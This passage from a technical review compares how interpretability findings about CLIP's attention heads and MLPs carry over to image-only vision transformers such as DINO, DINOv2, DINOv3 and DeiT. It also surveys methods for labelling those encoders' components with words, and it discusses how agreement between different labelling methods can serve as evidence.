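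The later layers differ more. In DINO and MoCo-v3, the class token's average attention forms a blob in the middle of the picture, where photographers tend to put the subject. In CLIP and the supervised model, it forms sparse repeating patterns with no obvious spatial meaning. CLIP therefore resembles the supervised model more than it resembles DINO, although the models were also trained on different images.

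CLIP and DINOv2 also both have outlier patch tokens with unusually large norms. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) describes them in DINOv2, where they disappear if the model trains with registers, extra tokens that correspond to no part of the image. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) shows that changing the activations of particular neurons in OpenCLIP moves the outliers onto an added token, and the class token's attention moves with them. Changing the same number of random neurons doesn't have this effect. Since DINOv2 trains without captions, captions evidently aren't needed to produce these outliers. A heatmap from either model may have bright spots that have little to do with the object.

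The best evidence that heads in image-only models specialize comes from *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers* (Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa, 2025). They trained 36 small transformers on ImageNet, half with labels and half with DINO's method, using the same architecture and images for both groups. They treated the point where a head attends most as its gaze, and compared it with the gaze of people watching the same videos. The later heads of the DINO models fell into three clusters. About 20% of these heads attended to key points such as a character's eyes, 60% to whole figures and 20% to the background. The supervised models' gaze was much less like people's than the DINO models' gaze was.

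These clusters describe where a head gets its information, but not what it passes on. A head that attends to a face could contribute information about identity, expression or skin colour. The division may also be weaker in DINOv2. In an example from *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, every head attended at least partly to the same box behind some doughnuts, and individual heads picked out single doughnuts only after training with an extra loss.

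### The geometry of a head's output

*ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) studied the vectors that heads add to the final representation. It recorded these vectors for 80,000 ImageNet images in the large versions of CLIP, OpenCLIP, BLIP (another model trained on images and text), a supervised vision transformer and DINOv2.

They estimated the number of dimensions in these contributions in two ways. The linear estimate is the number of principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance. The non-linear one, TwoNN, uses each point's distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the points locally fill $d$ dimensions, then

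$$P\!\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1}\le\mu\right)=1-\mu^{-d}\qquad(\mu\ge1),$$

so the more dimensions there are, the closer the ratio tends to be to 1. For points spread around a circle, the linear estimate is two and TwoNN gives about one, because a circle is a curved line.

The same pattern appeared in all five encoders. In the early layers, both estimates of dimension are low and close together, and the first principal component explains about half of a head's variance. In deeper layers, the linear estimate keeps rising, while TwoNN peaks around the middle of the network and then falls. By the last layers, the first component explains only about a tenth of the variance. The outputs of late heads therefore lie on curved surfaces with few dimensions, whether or not the model learned from text. This suits TextSpan poorly, because it describes a head by a list of straight axes and is mostly applied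 to late layers.

The figures for the last layer's MLP show how easily such a comparison can mislead.

| Encoder | Numbers in the output vector | Linear estimate | TwoNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 768 | 533 | 19.5 |
| OpenCLIP | 768 | 474 | 17.6 |
| BLIP | 256 | 184 | 16.0 |
| Supervised | 1,024 | 922 | 19.1 |
| DINOv2 | 1,024 | 917 | 15.4 |

The five encoders are similarly complex by the TwoNN estimate. The linear estimate makes the two image-only encoders look far more complex than CLIP, OpenCLIP and BLIP, but the vectors of those three have already been projected into a smaller shared space.

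Basile and colleagues also tested whether a head uses the same directions on different kinds of images. They computed its principal components on ImageNet and on 13 other datasets, including satellite photographs, traffic signs, handwritten digits and random noise. To compare two datasets, they repeatedly paired the most similar remaining components. The $n$-th pair's score is $s_n=a_nb_n\cos_n$, where $\cos_n$ is the cosine similarity of the two components and $a_n$ and $b_n$ are their weights (for example, their singular values). The overall similarity is $\sqrt{\sum_n s_n^2}$ divided by a normalising term that keeps it between 0 and 1.

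The early heads used almost the same directions on every dataset. In the last layers, only a few heads stood out on each dataset. When similarity to ImageNet was averaged over all heads, every encoder ranked the datasets in nearly the same order, with a mean correlation of 0.97. This agreement mostly reflects the datasets and is not strong evidence that the encoders work alike, since in any competent encoder, photographs of scenes should be closer to ImageNet than handwritten digits are. An average over hundreds of heads also can't show whether any one head in DINOv2 has a counterpart in CLIP.

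More fundamentally, we can't identify a head's role from geometry alone, because the geometry doesn't depend on which image produced which output vector. If we reassigned a head's 80,000 output vectors to the images at random, they would no longer provide any information about the pictures, but the head's principal components and both dimension estimates would be exactly the same. A DINOv2 head with ten dimensions might record colours, dog breeds or nothing recognisable. We would expect a specialised head to have few dimensions, but a low count doesn't prove specialisation.

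Basile and colleagues needed text to interpret the directions, and they did this only for OpenCLIP. One head with labels about numbers was highly active on both handwritten digits and house numbers, which supports its labels. Another head, in layer 22, shows that even in CLIP, a head with a clear label can do more than the label suggests. This head is known for letters, and its first principal component in the class token matches texts about letters. In the patch tokens, however, the texts for the first component include a vast natural landscape and an irregular shape, and letters appear only in the second component.

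### Reading parts through the model's own class vectors

Supervised encoders do have their own vocabulary, as the DeiT reference test showed. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) used it in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, before anyone mapped components into CLIP space. They borrowed the idea from language model research, which multiplies a hidden vector by the output matrix to see which words score highest. For a token $x$ and a matrix $E$ with one row per class, the scores are $Ex$. If the correct class ranks $k$ out of $C$, counting from zero, the token's class identifiability is $1-k/C$.

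In the last layer of a base-size model with 32-pixel patches, the correct class had the highest score in 61% of the patch tokens, compared with 73% in a large model with smaller patches. This is surprising because training applies the class vectors only to the class token. When Vilas and colleagues blocked attention between patches, the 61% fell to 0.1%, so identifying the class from a patch token depends on information from other patches. When they deleted all the patches that showed the object, the correct class still had the highest score in 39% of the remaining background patches, down from 56%. A patch token in a late layer can therefore count as evidence for "zebra" partly because the class vector reflects the usual surroundings of zebras, and not only because the token received information from the animal.

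In their comparison of attention with MLPs, the MLP weights in the late layers of supervised models matched the class vectors more closely than the attention weights did, and the match usually peaked around the second-to-last block. This need not conflict with the finding that CLIP's MLPs hardly matter, because that finding covers only direct contributions. An MLP around the second-to-last block can also write class information onto the patch tokens, which the last attention layer can then read. CLIP's MLPs could be important in the same indirect way.

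Vilas and colleagues also trained separate linear classifiers on the tokens. In some layers, these classifiers recognised classes more accurately than the model's own class vectors did, but their scores didn't reliably predict which tokens influenced the model's decision. The same may be true of the classifiers that researchers add to DINO and DINOv2.

*The Explainability Illusion* (October 2026) tests whether this way of reading patches works in general. For each image, it compares the correct class's average score on the object's patches with its average on the background, which should be lower if the method works. The table gives the percentage of images where the object scored higher, using an ImageNet classifier that DINOv2's developers added after the main training.

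| Size of DINOv2 | Without registers | With registers |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 96.7 | 97.7 |
| Base | 94.4 | 97.9 |
| Large | 63.5 | 41.1 |
| Giant | 75.6 | 96.8 |

The large model is the exception, and registers don't help it. In its last layer, the object scored higher for most subjects other than animals, while the scores for animals showed no clear pattern.

All the CLIP-style models in the study were inverted, meaning that the background usually scored higher than the object. For the base CLIP model with 16-pixel patches, the object scored higher in 2.0% of images. Inversion also occurred without caption training. For the small DeiT model, which learned from class labels, the figure was 1.4%, though for the base DeiT it was 92.2%. All of these models classify images well.

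For example, a patch of a cat could carry +1 on the cat axis, which the last attention layer copies to the class token, or −1, which the layer multiplies by −1. The class token receives +1 in both cases, but a map of the patch scores looks inverted in the second. The paper proves more generally that one-layer transformers with different weights can all compute the best possible classifier, with identical outputs, yet produce correct, inverted or uninformative maps. In experiments with larger networks on artificial data, changing only the random seed sometimes switched the maps from one of these types to another.

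This makes it risky to generalise from one model size to another, or to attribute a difference between two encoders to their training method when a different seed might have produced it. It doesn't undermine the heatmaps of Gandelsman and colleagues, because they include the matrix that turns a token into what the head adds, so a reversed sign cancels out. CLIP's heatmaps located objects well despite its inverted patches.

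### CLIP and DINO trained on the same images

In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of captions from that of the training images. They trained CLIP and DINO from scratch with the same architecture on the same 10 million images for 20 epochs, giving the captions only to CLIP. A linear classifier on the frozen features reached almost the same ImageNet accuracy for both models, but the accuracies differed more on finer distinctions.

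| Test | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| Models of car | 74.7% | 54.1% |
| Species of bird | 52.3% | 43.0% |
| Species of flower | 78.7% | 80.7% |
| Questions about text in images | 47.5% | 40.0% |

For the last row, the researchers connected each encoder to a language model. On other kinds of questions, the two encoders did about equally well. The captions probably help with cars because they often name the car's model, but the flower results show that captions don't help with every fine distinction.

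To find out which image features each encoder captures, the researchers looked for pairs of images with a cosine similarity above 0.8 in one encoder and below 0.5 in the other. The pairs with high similarity in CLIP tended to show the same kind of object or the same written text, while those with high similarity in DINO shared colours or a visual style.

Two small tests in the appendix measured this. For images of different letters and digits, the average similarity was 0.877 in DINO and 0.713 in CLIP, so CLIP separated them better. For simple patterns such as grids and dots, it was 0.478 in DINO and 0.497 in CLIP. The second difference is tiny, and cosine similarities from separate spaces aren't directly comparable. Both results would also occur if DINO's similarities covered a wider range than CLIP's and letters scored near the top in both models because they look so alike. The accuracy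 on cars and on written text is better evidence of a difference in content, because it doesn't depend on the scale of the similarities.

If the difference also holds inside the network, more of DINO's heads should respond to colour and style, and fewer to writing. The controlled comparison covers only whole representations, but its two encoders would be well suited to testing this, because any difference between their heads would have to come from the training method or from chance. Training each model with several seeds would show how much is due to chance.

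### Word meaning in DINOv3

Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, found that the two largest DINOv3 models they tested had learned something about words without captions, despite the gap in reading text.

They printed 1,481 words and names, plus 80 invented words, onto the same 96 photographs. For each one they made a control image, in which a scrambled patch of texture replaced the letters. If $f$ is the encoder, $x_s\oplus w$ is photograph $s$ with word $w$ on it and $x_s\oplus\tilde w_s$ is the control, the word's direction is

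$$\tau_w=\hat\tau_w-\frac1{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\hat\tau_v,\qquad \hat\tau_w=\frac1{96}\sum_{s=1}^{96}\big[f(x_s\oplus w)-f(x_s\oplus\tilde w_s)\big],$$

where $V$ is the whole vocabulary. The subtraction removes most of the effect of the photograph and of having something printed on it. The researchers then checked whether words with related meanings had similar directions. For "germany", the nearest word in the DINOv3-H model was "berlin". In the giant version of DINOv2, it was "meatloaf".

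The table shows how often a country's capital, or a word's synonym, was among its ten nearest neighbours out of 1,560. The last column uses photographs of 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of printed words. It shows how often the class a word names was among the ten classes whose average image was closest to the word's direction.

| Encoder | Capital | Synonym | Matching photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
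| DINOv3-H | 0.600 | 0.060 | 0.645 |
| DINOv3-7B | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.325 |
| DINOv3-L | 0.117 | 0.013 | 0.120 |
| DINOv2-G | 0.000 | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| CLIP-B | 0.550 | 0.200 | 0.855 |
| Untrained transformer | 0.017 | 0.007 | 0.005 |

With 60 countries, the difference between 0.600 and 0.550 is three capitals, so DINOv3-H and CLIP are effectively tied on this test. CLIP is clearly better at synonyms, despite being much smaller. Spelling can't explain the capitals result, because the untrained network and DINOv2 found many words that differ by one letter but almost no capitals. Size alone isn't enough either, since Web-DINO-1B, another self-supervised model with about a billion parameters, found no capitals.

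Gjølbye and colleagues don't know where DINOv3 learned this. Its training images come mainly from public Instagram posts, where words can appear next to the things they name or next to other words. A picture with both "Germany" and "Berlin" written on it contains some of the same information as a sentence with both words.

DINOv3 and DeiT were both trained without captions, but describing them as "trained without language" is misleading. DINOv3 was exposed to written language during training, and each of DeiT's class labels stands for a category that people had already named.

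If a head in DINOv3 resembled one in CLIP, we couldn't conclude that visual experience alone leads to such a head, because both models may have learned it partly from words. DINOv2 is a better comparison, since it shows no sign of representing what printed words mean. A model trained with DINOv3's method on images without visible text would be better still. Labels also need more care, because an aligner might correctly label a DINOv3 component "Germany" when the component responds to the printed name and not to any German scenery.

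### Which findings about CLIP's heads carry over

An appendix to *ResiDual* comes closest to repeating the CLIP experiments on image-only encoders. Basile and colleagues replaced the text vectors with class prototypes, each the average of the model's own vectors for that class's training images. They then deleted everything except some attention heads and measured accuracy on ten datasets. Five per cent of the heads is about 19 out of 384, and the "best" heads are those that classified labelled images most accurately by themselves.

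| Encoder | Classifier | Whole model | All heads, nothing else | Best 5% of heads | Random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | text | 70% | 62% | 73% | 33% |
| CLIP | text | 69% | 61% | 69% | 31% |
| Supervised | prototypes | 58% | 62% | 56% | 32% |
| DINOv2 | prototypes | 63% | 62% | 61% | 23% |

Deleting all the MLP contributions lowered DINOv2's accuracy by only one point and improved the supervised model, so CLIP isn't the only model in which MLPs have a small direct role. In every encoder, about 19 well-chosen heads were nearly as accurate as the whole model or better. Random heads did much worse, but they were drawn from all layers, so the chosen heads may have done better simply because they were in late layers.

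Roles may be less sharply divided among heads in DINOv2 than in OpenCLIP. On handwritten digits, keeping only the best heads raised OpenCLIP's accuracy from 54% to 85% but lowered DINOv2's from 65% to 55%. This is consistent with OpenCLIP having a few heads for numbers and DINOv2 spreading the same information over many. However, the result may also reflect the different classifiers used. DINOv2's prototypes are averages of its complete output, so they already suit the whole model, while OpenCLIP's text vectors may fit a few heads better than the whole. Running OpenCLIP with prototypes too would remove the difference in classifiers.

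Basile and colleagues also chose heads without labels, using two methods. In the first, they chose heads by how closely each head's output followed the whole model's output. In the second, they used the component score of Balasubramanian and colleagues, restricted to the directions of the task's classes. If heads had sharply separate roles, the second method should do much better. It raised average accuracy from 71% to 73% in OpenCLIP, and by only one point in DINOv2 and in the supervised model. Most of OpenCLIP's gain came from the two digit datasets, which again suggests that some heads specialize in numbers.

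The table sorts the main findings about CLIP by how well they hold in other encoders.

| Finding in CLIP | In image-only encoders |
|---|---|
| MLPs add little directly | Holds in DINOv2 and the supervised transformer |
| Head outputs have few dimensions | Holds in both |
| The last few layers make most of the direct contribution | Holds in DINOv2, but not in DINO or DeiT |
| Some heads have a single role | Holds in part: DINO's heads divide up the image, but roles seem to be spread over more components |
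| Particular heads handle counting, colours or letters | Untested without an aligner |

The last row could be tested without any translation. To look for a counting head in DINOv2, one could make pictures that differ only in the number of objects, then see which heads' contributions change and whether the same heads also react to changes in colour or position. The experiment on printed words could be taken apart in a similar way. Since the final vector is a sum of contributions, each word's direction is also a sum,

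$$\tau_w=\sum_i\tau_w^{(i)},$$

where $\tau_w^{(i)}$ is the same average difference computed from component $i$ alone. Repeating the search for capitals with each head's part would show whether DINOv3 keeps its knowledge of words in a few heads or spreads it across the network.

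## Other ways to connect image-only encoders to words

Linking DINOv2's vectors to words would make it easier to find out whether it has an attention head for colours or counting. An affine aligner into CLIP's image space is one way to do this. Researchers have also mapped text into the image encoder's own space, trained new text encoders and attached language models. Most of them wanted to segment or describe images rather than explain components, but some of their methods would also work on components. These methods make different mistakes from a CLIP aligner, so they could help expose its errors.

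### Mapping text into the encoder's space

Suppose a map $\psi$ turns a text $t$ into a vector in the encoder's own space. If the image's final vector $z$ is the sum of the contributions $c_i$, then

$$\langle z,\psi(t)\rangle=\sum_i\langle c_i,\psi(t)\rangle .$$

Unlike an aligner on the image side, $\psi$ doesn't have to be linear, because the contributions never pass through it.

A reversed map, from CLIP into the encoder's space, could also reveal signals that the original map loses. In the earlier fur example, the loss didn't show because the map fit CLIP perfectly. If we map texts about types of animal into the encoder's space, TextSpan can account for only a tenth of the variance there, which shows that something is missing.

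If $\psi$ is linear, with $\psi(t)=At$, then $\langle z,At\rangle=\langle A^{\top}z,t\rangle$. Apart from length normalisation, the reversed map therefore gives the same scores as a shared aligner with matrix $A^{\top}$, and the two differ only in how they are trained.

Talk2DINO, from Barsellotti, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *Talking to DINO*, maps CLIP's text embeddings to DINOv2's patch vectors using

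$$\psi(t)=W_b^{\top}\tanh(W_a^{\top}t+b_a)+b_b .$$

Training changes only this small map, using about 80,000 captioned photographs, while CLIP and DINOv2 stay frozen. A caption often describes only part of a photograph, so the method uses the attention heads in DINOv2's last layer to pick out regions. For each head, it averages the final patch vectors, weighted by that head's attention. Training moves the caption's vector towards the average that best matches it and away from those of other photographs.

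The method describes patches and uses the heads only to select regions. It averages finished patch vectors rather than the head's own output, so a match with "dog" means that the head attended to a dog, not that it added any information about dogs.

The table compares base-size encoders on Pascal VOC, a set of photographs with 20 kinds of object. The last column shows the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on labelled patches.

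| Encoder | Segmentation from text (mIoU) | Patches classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 with registers | 87.1% | 97% |
| DINOv2 without registers | 74.2% | 96% |
| CLIP | 55.4% | 89% |
| DINO | 27.3% | 73% |
| MAE | 9.5% | 56% |

DINOv2 with registers and DINOv2 without them score almost the same in the last column but 13 points apart in the other. Barsellotti and colleagues attribute this gap to outlier tokens in the version without registers, which spoil the attention maps that the training relies on. Translation can therefore fail even when the patches contain the right information. Such a failure may partly explain DINO's poor result too, although its patches also seem to carry less information about categories.

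Replacing $\psi$ with a linear map lowered scores by at most two points on each of five benchmarks. This supports using linear aligners, at least for DINOv2 and the everyday objects and scenes in those benchmarks. The most useful version for describing components may be one that Barsellotti and colleagues tried only for comparison, in which they matched captions directly with the class token. It did worse on most of the segmentation benchmarks, but most component methods split the class token into contributions.

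### Class names without CLIP

The DeiT reference test could use only ImageNet's 1,000 class names. In *Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2025) extend the vocabulary to other phrases. They encode each class name with a text-only sentence encoder, then train a small non-linear network to predict the classifier's vector for that class from the encoding. Training takes about ten seconds and uses the 1,000 names and no images. The trained network can place any phrase, such as "a freshwater fish", in the classifier's space.

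They tested the map by training it on 900 classes and classifying photographs of the other 100. When the classifier chose among only the 100 new classes, accuracy was 50.9% for a ResNet-50 and 43.5% for DINOv2, compared with 1% for guessing. So the map evidently generalises to new objects. It did worse on textures. With all 1,000 class names used for training, DINOv2 reached 17.7% on a dataset of 47 textures, compared with about 2% for guessing. A texture label from this map, such as "striped", would therefore need other evidence to support it.

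Sammani and Deligiannis compare phrases with whole-image features. One could also compare phrases with a head's contribution, since the class vectors and the contributions share a space. However, their DINOv2 was fine-tuned on ImageNet's labels, so the results don't apply directly to the original self-supervised model. They also generate full sentences with GPT-2 and use CLIP to choose the best one, which reintroduces CLIP, but labeling components wouldn't require that step.

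With so few training examples, the map probably puts some phrases in the wrong place. One transformer's top phrase for a photograph of a tench, a fish, was "10 legs". Sammani and Deligiannis suggest that the model represented the fins in several patches as legs, but it seems at least as likely that the map misplaced the phrase.

A related method, TextUnlock, maps image features into a sentence encoder's space. Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025) developed it in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, partly because explaining DINO through CLIP may attribute CLIP's biases, such as sensitivity to printed words, to DINO. They trained a small network on ImageNet's training photographs to reproduce the original classifier's probabilities for the class names. With DINOv2, the translated features classified 84.4% of test images correctly, compared with 84.2% for the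 original classifier. Because the network applied to the image features is non-linear, it describes whole images and can't translate each component's contribution separately.

Nearly identical accuracy doesn't show that the other words are right. The sentence encoder places "goldfish" near "orange" and "fins". If a classifier recognised goldfish by shape alone, TextUnlock could still output "orange", because the association comes from language. Sammani and colleagues found a more obvious mistake with the drake, a bird, which the method linked to "Rihanna" because the sentence encoder associated the word "drake" more strongly with the musician.

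### A text encoder trained for DINOv2

dino.txt avoids an existing text space altogether. Jose, Moutakanni and colleagues (2024), in *DINOv2 Meets Text*, trained a text encoder from scratch to match captions with images, much as in CLIP, but kept DINOv2 frozen. The captions came from a pool of 2.3 billion image-text pairs from the web. The result describes both whole images and patches, because each text vector has two halves, one matched to the class token and the other to the average of the patches.

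Like the DINOv3 version, the full method adds two trainable transformer blocks on the vision side. Component contributions can't pass through these blocks separately, but the study also reports results without them.

| Trainable blocks after DINOv2 | ImageNet accuracy | Finding the right image for a caption | Segmentation (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 35.1% | 18.2% |
| One | 79.8% | 40.8% | 20.5% |
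| Two | 79.7% | 42.1% | 20.4% |

The blocks help match captions with images but make no difference to classification. Without them, the text encoder is trained directly against DINOv2's output, so the class-token half of each text vector lies in DINOv2's space. One could run TextSpan on DINOv2's heads with these vectors and no aligner. Jose and colleagues don't do this, but they have trained the kind of model it requires. The method should also work for the original DINO, since a text encoder trained against that model reached 71.3% on ImageNet.

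Such a text encoder could also help detect labels that come from correlations. For example, a CLIP aligner can assign the label "a cow" to a signal from the image encoder that records grass but not cows. That image encoder's own space has only a grass axis, so the text encoder would give "grass" and "a cow" nearly the same vector. The label might still be wrong, but the overlap would show that the image encoder can't distinguish the two.

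However, captions introduce their own correlations. In one bathroom photograph, dino.txt labelled part of a wall "shower". Jose and colleagues suggest that the patch vectors include some context from the rest of the image.

### Language models as readers

A language model can generate descriptions of an encoder's output vectors if a small trained layer converts those vectors into a form the model can use. *Learned Visual Features to Textual Explanations* (2023) did this for a frozen image classifier and used the many generated sentences to look for misleading cues within a class.

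*VISTA*, the method from *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, labels individual image patches. It trains one linear layer between a frozen image encoder and a frozen language model, first on 595,000 image-caption pairs and then on 665,000 examples of instructions about images. The language model has a sparse autoencoder trained on text, whose features already have written descriptions. An extra penalty pushes the converted patches towards vectors that this autoencoder can reconstruct. A patch that activates the feature for "cat" is then labelled "cat".

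In the heatmap tests, these labels were in the right place far more often for DINOv2 than for CLIP. To check what the labels mean, the researchers added the direction for a new object, such as a dog, to the converted patches showing a cat, and asked the language model to describe the picture. With DINOv2, the replacement fully succeeded in 59 of 100 images, compared with 3 when they trained the linear layer without the penalty.

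That is good evidence that the language model uses these directions as the labels suggest. It is weaker evidence about DINOv2, because the change happens after DINOv2 has run. The penalty also favours concepts the language model already has, so visual distinctions it has no feature for may disappear.

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, intervene inside the image encoder instead. They train a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features on a middle layer, using ImageNet. They then give the encoder a blank white image, add one feature's direction $d_i$ to the vector at every position,

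$$z\;\leftarrow\;z+\alpha d_i ,$$

and ask the attached language model what it sees. The answer becomes the feature's label, and the language model needs no further training.

The usual alternative is to show a language model the images that most activate a feature, but the model can label the wrong thing when several things often appear together. For one feature, this method produced the label "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering produced a description of thin, intertwining branches with berries. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features on which the two methods' segmentation scores differed most. In Gemma 3's encoder, 125 of the labels based on images with heatmaps named an animal when the feature responded to the background. Steering produced no such errors, but these features were chosen because the methods disagreed, so the problem is probably rarer overall.

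Steering didn't produce better labels in general. To test the labels, the researchers generated images of each one and checked whether the feature responded more to these images than to random photographs. In Gemma 3, the feature responded more to the generated images 68% of the time for labels from steering, 79% for labels from top images with heatmaps, and 84% for labels from a combination of both methods.

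They tested only the encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3, both of which had learned from text. VISTA shows that a language model can be attached to DINOv2, so the same experiment should be possible there, using a direction from a head's output instead of the sparse feature. The answer would include the head's effects through later layers, which direct contributions leave out.

### Agreement between translators

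If CompAlign labels a DINOv2 head "striped pattern", a second, independently trained translator can help check the label. CompAlign might have moved credit to this head from a similar one because of its random starting values, and the second translator would be unlikely to make the same mistake. But both might repeat an error that comes from the world or from captions, such as the association between cows and grass.

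The strength of agreement as evidence therefore depends on whether the translators' errors are independent. Suppose each translator labels 60% of components correctly, and two independent errors produce the same wrong label 10% of the time. In the second row of the table, half of each translator's errors come from a shared cause that gives both the same wrong label.

| Errors | Components on which the labels agree | Share of agreed labels that are correct |
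|---|---|---|
| Independent | 38% | 96% |
| Half from a shared cause | 66% | 69% |

Shared errors make the translators agree more often, so frequent agreement isn't reassuring in itself. How little the two methods have in common matters more than how often they agree. The next table compares the two methods with CompAlign, which uses both of CLIP's encoders and ImageNet photographs.

| Method | Describes | What it shares with CompAlign |
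|---|---|---|
| Talk2DINO | patches | CLIP's text encoder |
| Text-to-classifier map | whole images | ImageNet, through the classifier's vectors |
| TextUnlock | whole images | ImageNet photographs |
| dino.txt | whole images and patches | associations in web captions |
| VISTA | patches | associations in captions |
| Steering | learned features | ImageNet photographs, for the sparse autoencoder |

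None of these studies labels the same component of an image-only encoder with two independently trained translators and compares the labels. The closest is a test by Sammani and colleagues, who compared the concepts that TextUnlock found in DINOv2's features with those that CLIP found in the same images. The normalised mutual information was 0.681, on a scale from 0 for unrelated lists to 1 for perfect agreement. However, CLIP used its own image vectors, so the image encoders differed as well as the translators. Mutual information also measures how well one list predicts the other, so it would be just as high if one method consistently wrote "cat" where the other wrote "dog". The study reports no chance level for this comparison.

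Ferrando and colleagues provide some evidence that agreement between the two labeling methods can identify better labels. The more similar a feature's label from top images was to its label from steering, the better it did in the tests with generated pictures, in both encoders. But the same language model wrote both labels, and the two methods may simply agree most on features that are easy to describe.

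Comparing methods that use the same kind of aligner is less informative. In an example from *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, Text-to-Concept and TEXTER both explained the classification of a brambling, a small bird, by the seeds on the ground. FaithTrace named the bird's orange mottled plumage, which is more specific to the species. All three methods go through CLIP, so agreement among them wouldn't rule out an error in the aligner.

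Researchers could use DeiT to test how reliable a name is when two translators agree on it, because DeiT's class vectors provide reference names for each component. They could translate the components with CompAlign and with a text encoder trained against a frozen DeiT, as in dino.txt but without the extra blocks. The text-to-classifier map would be a poor choice because it learns from the same class vectors that supply the reference. If the names that both translators chose matched the reference much more often than the names that only one chose, agreement would be a useful test for DINO and DINOv2 as well.
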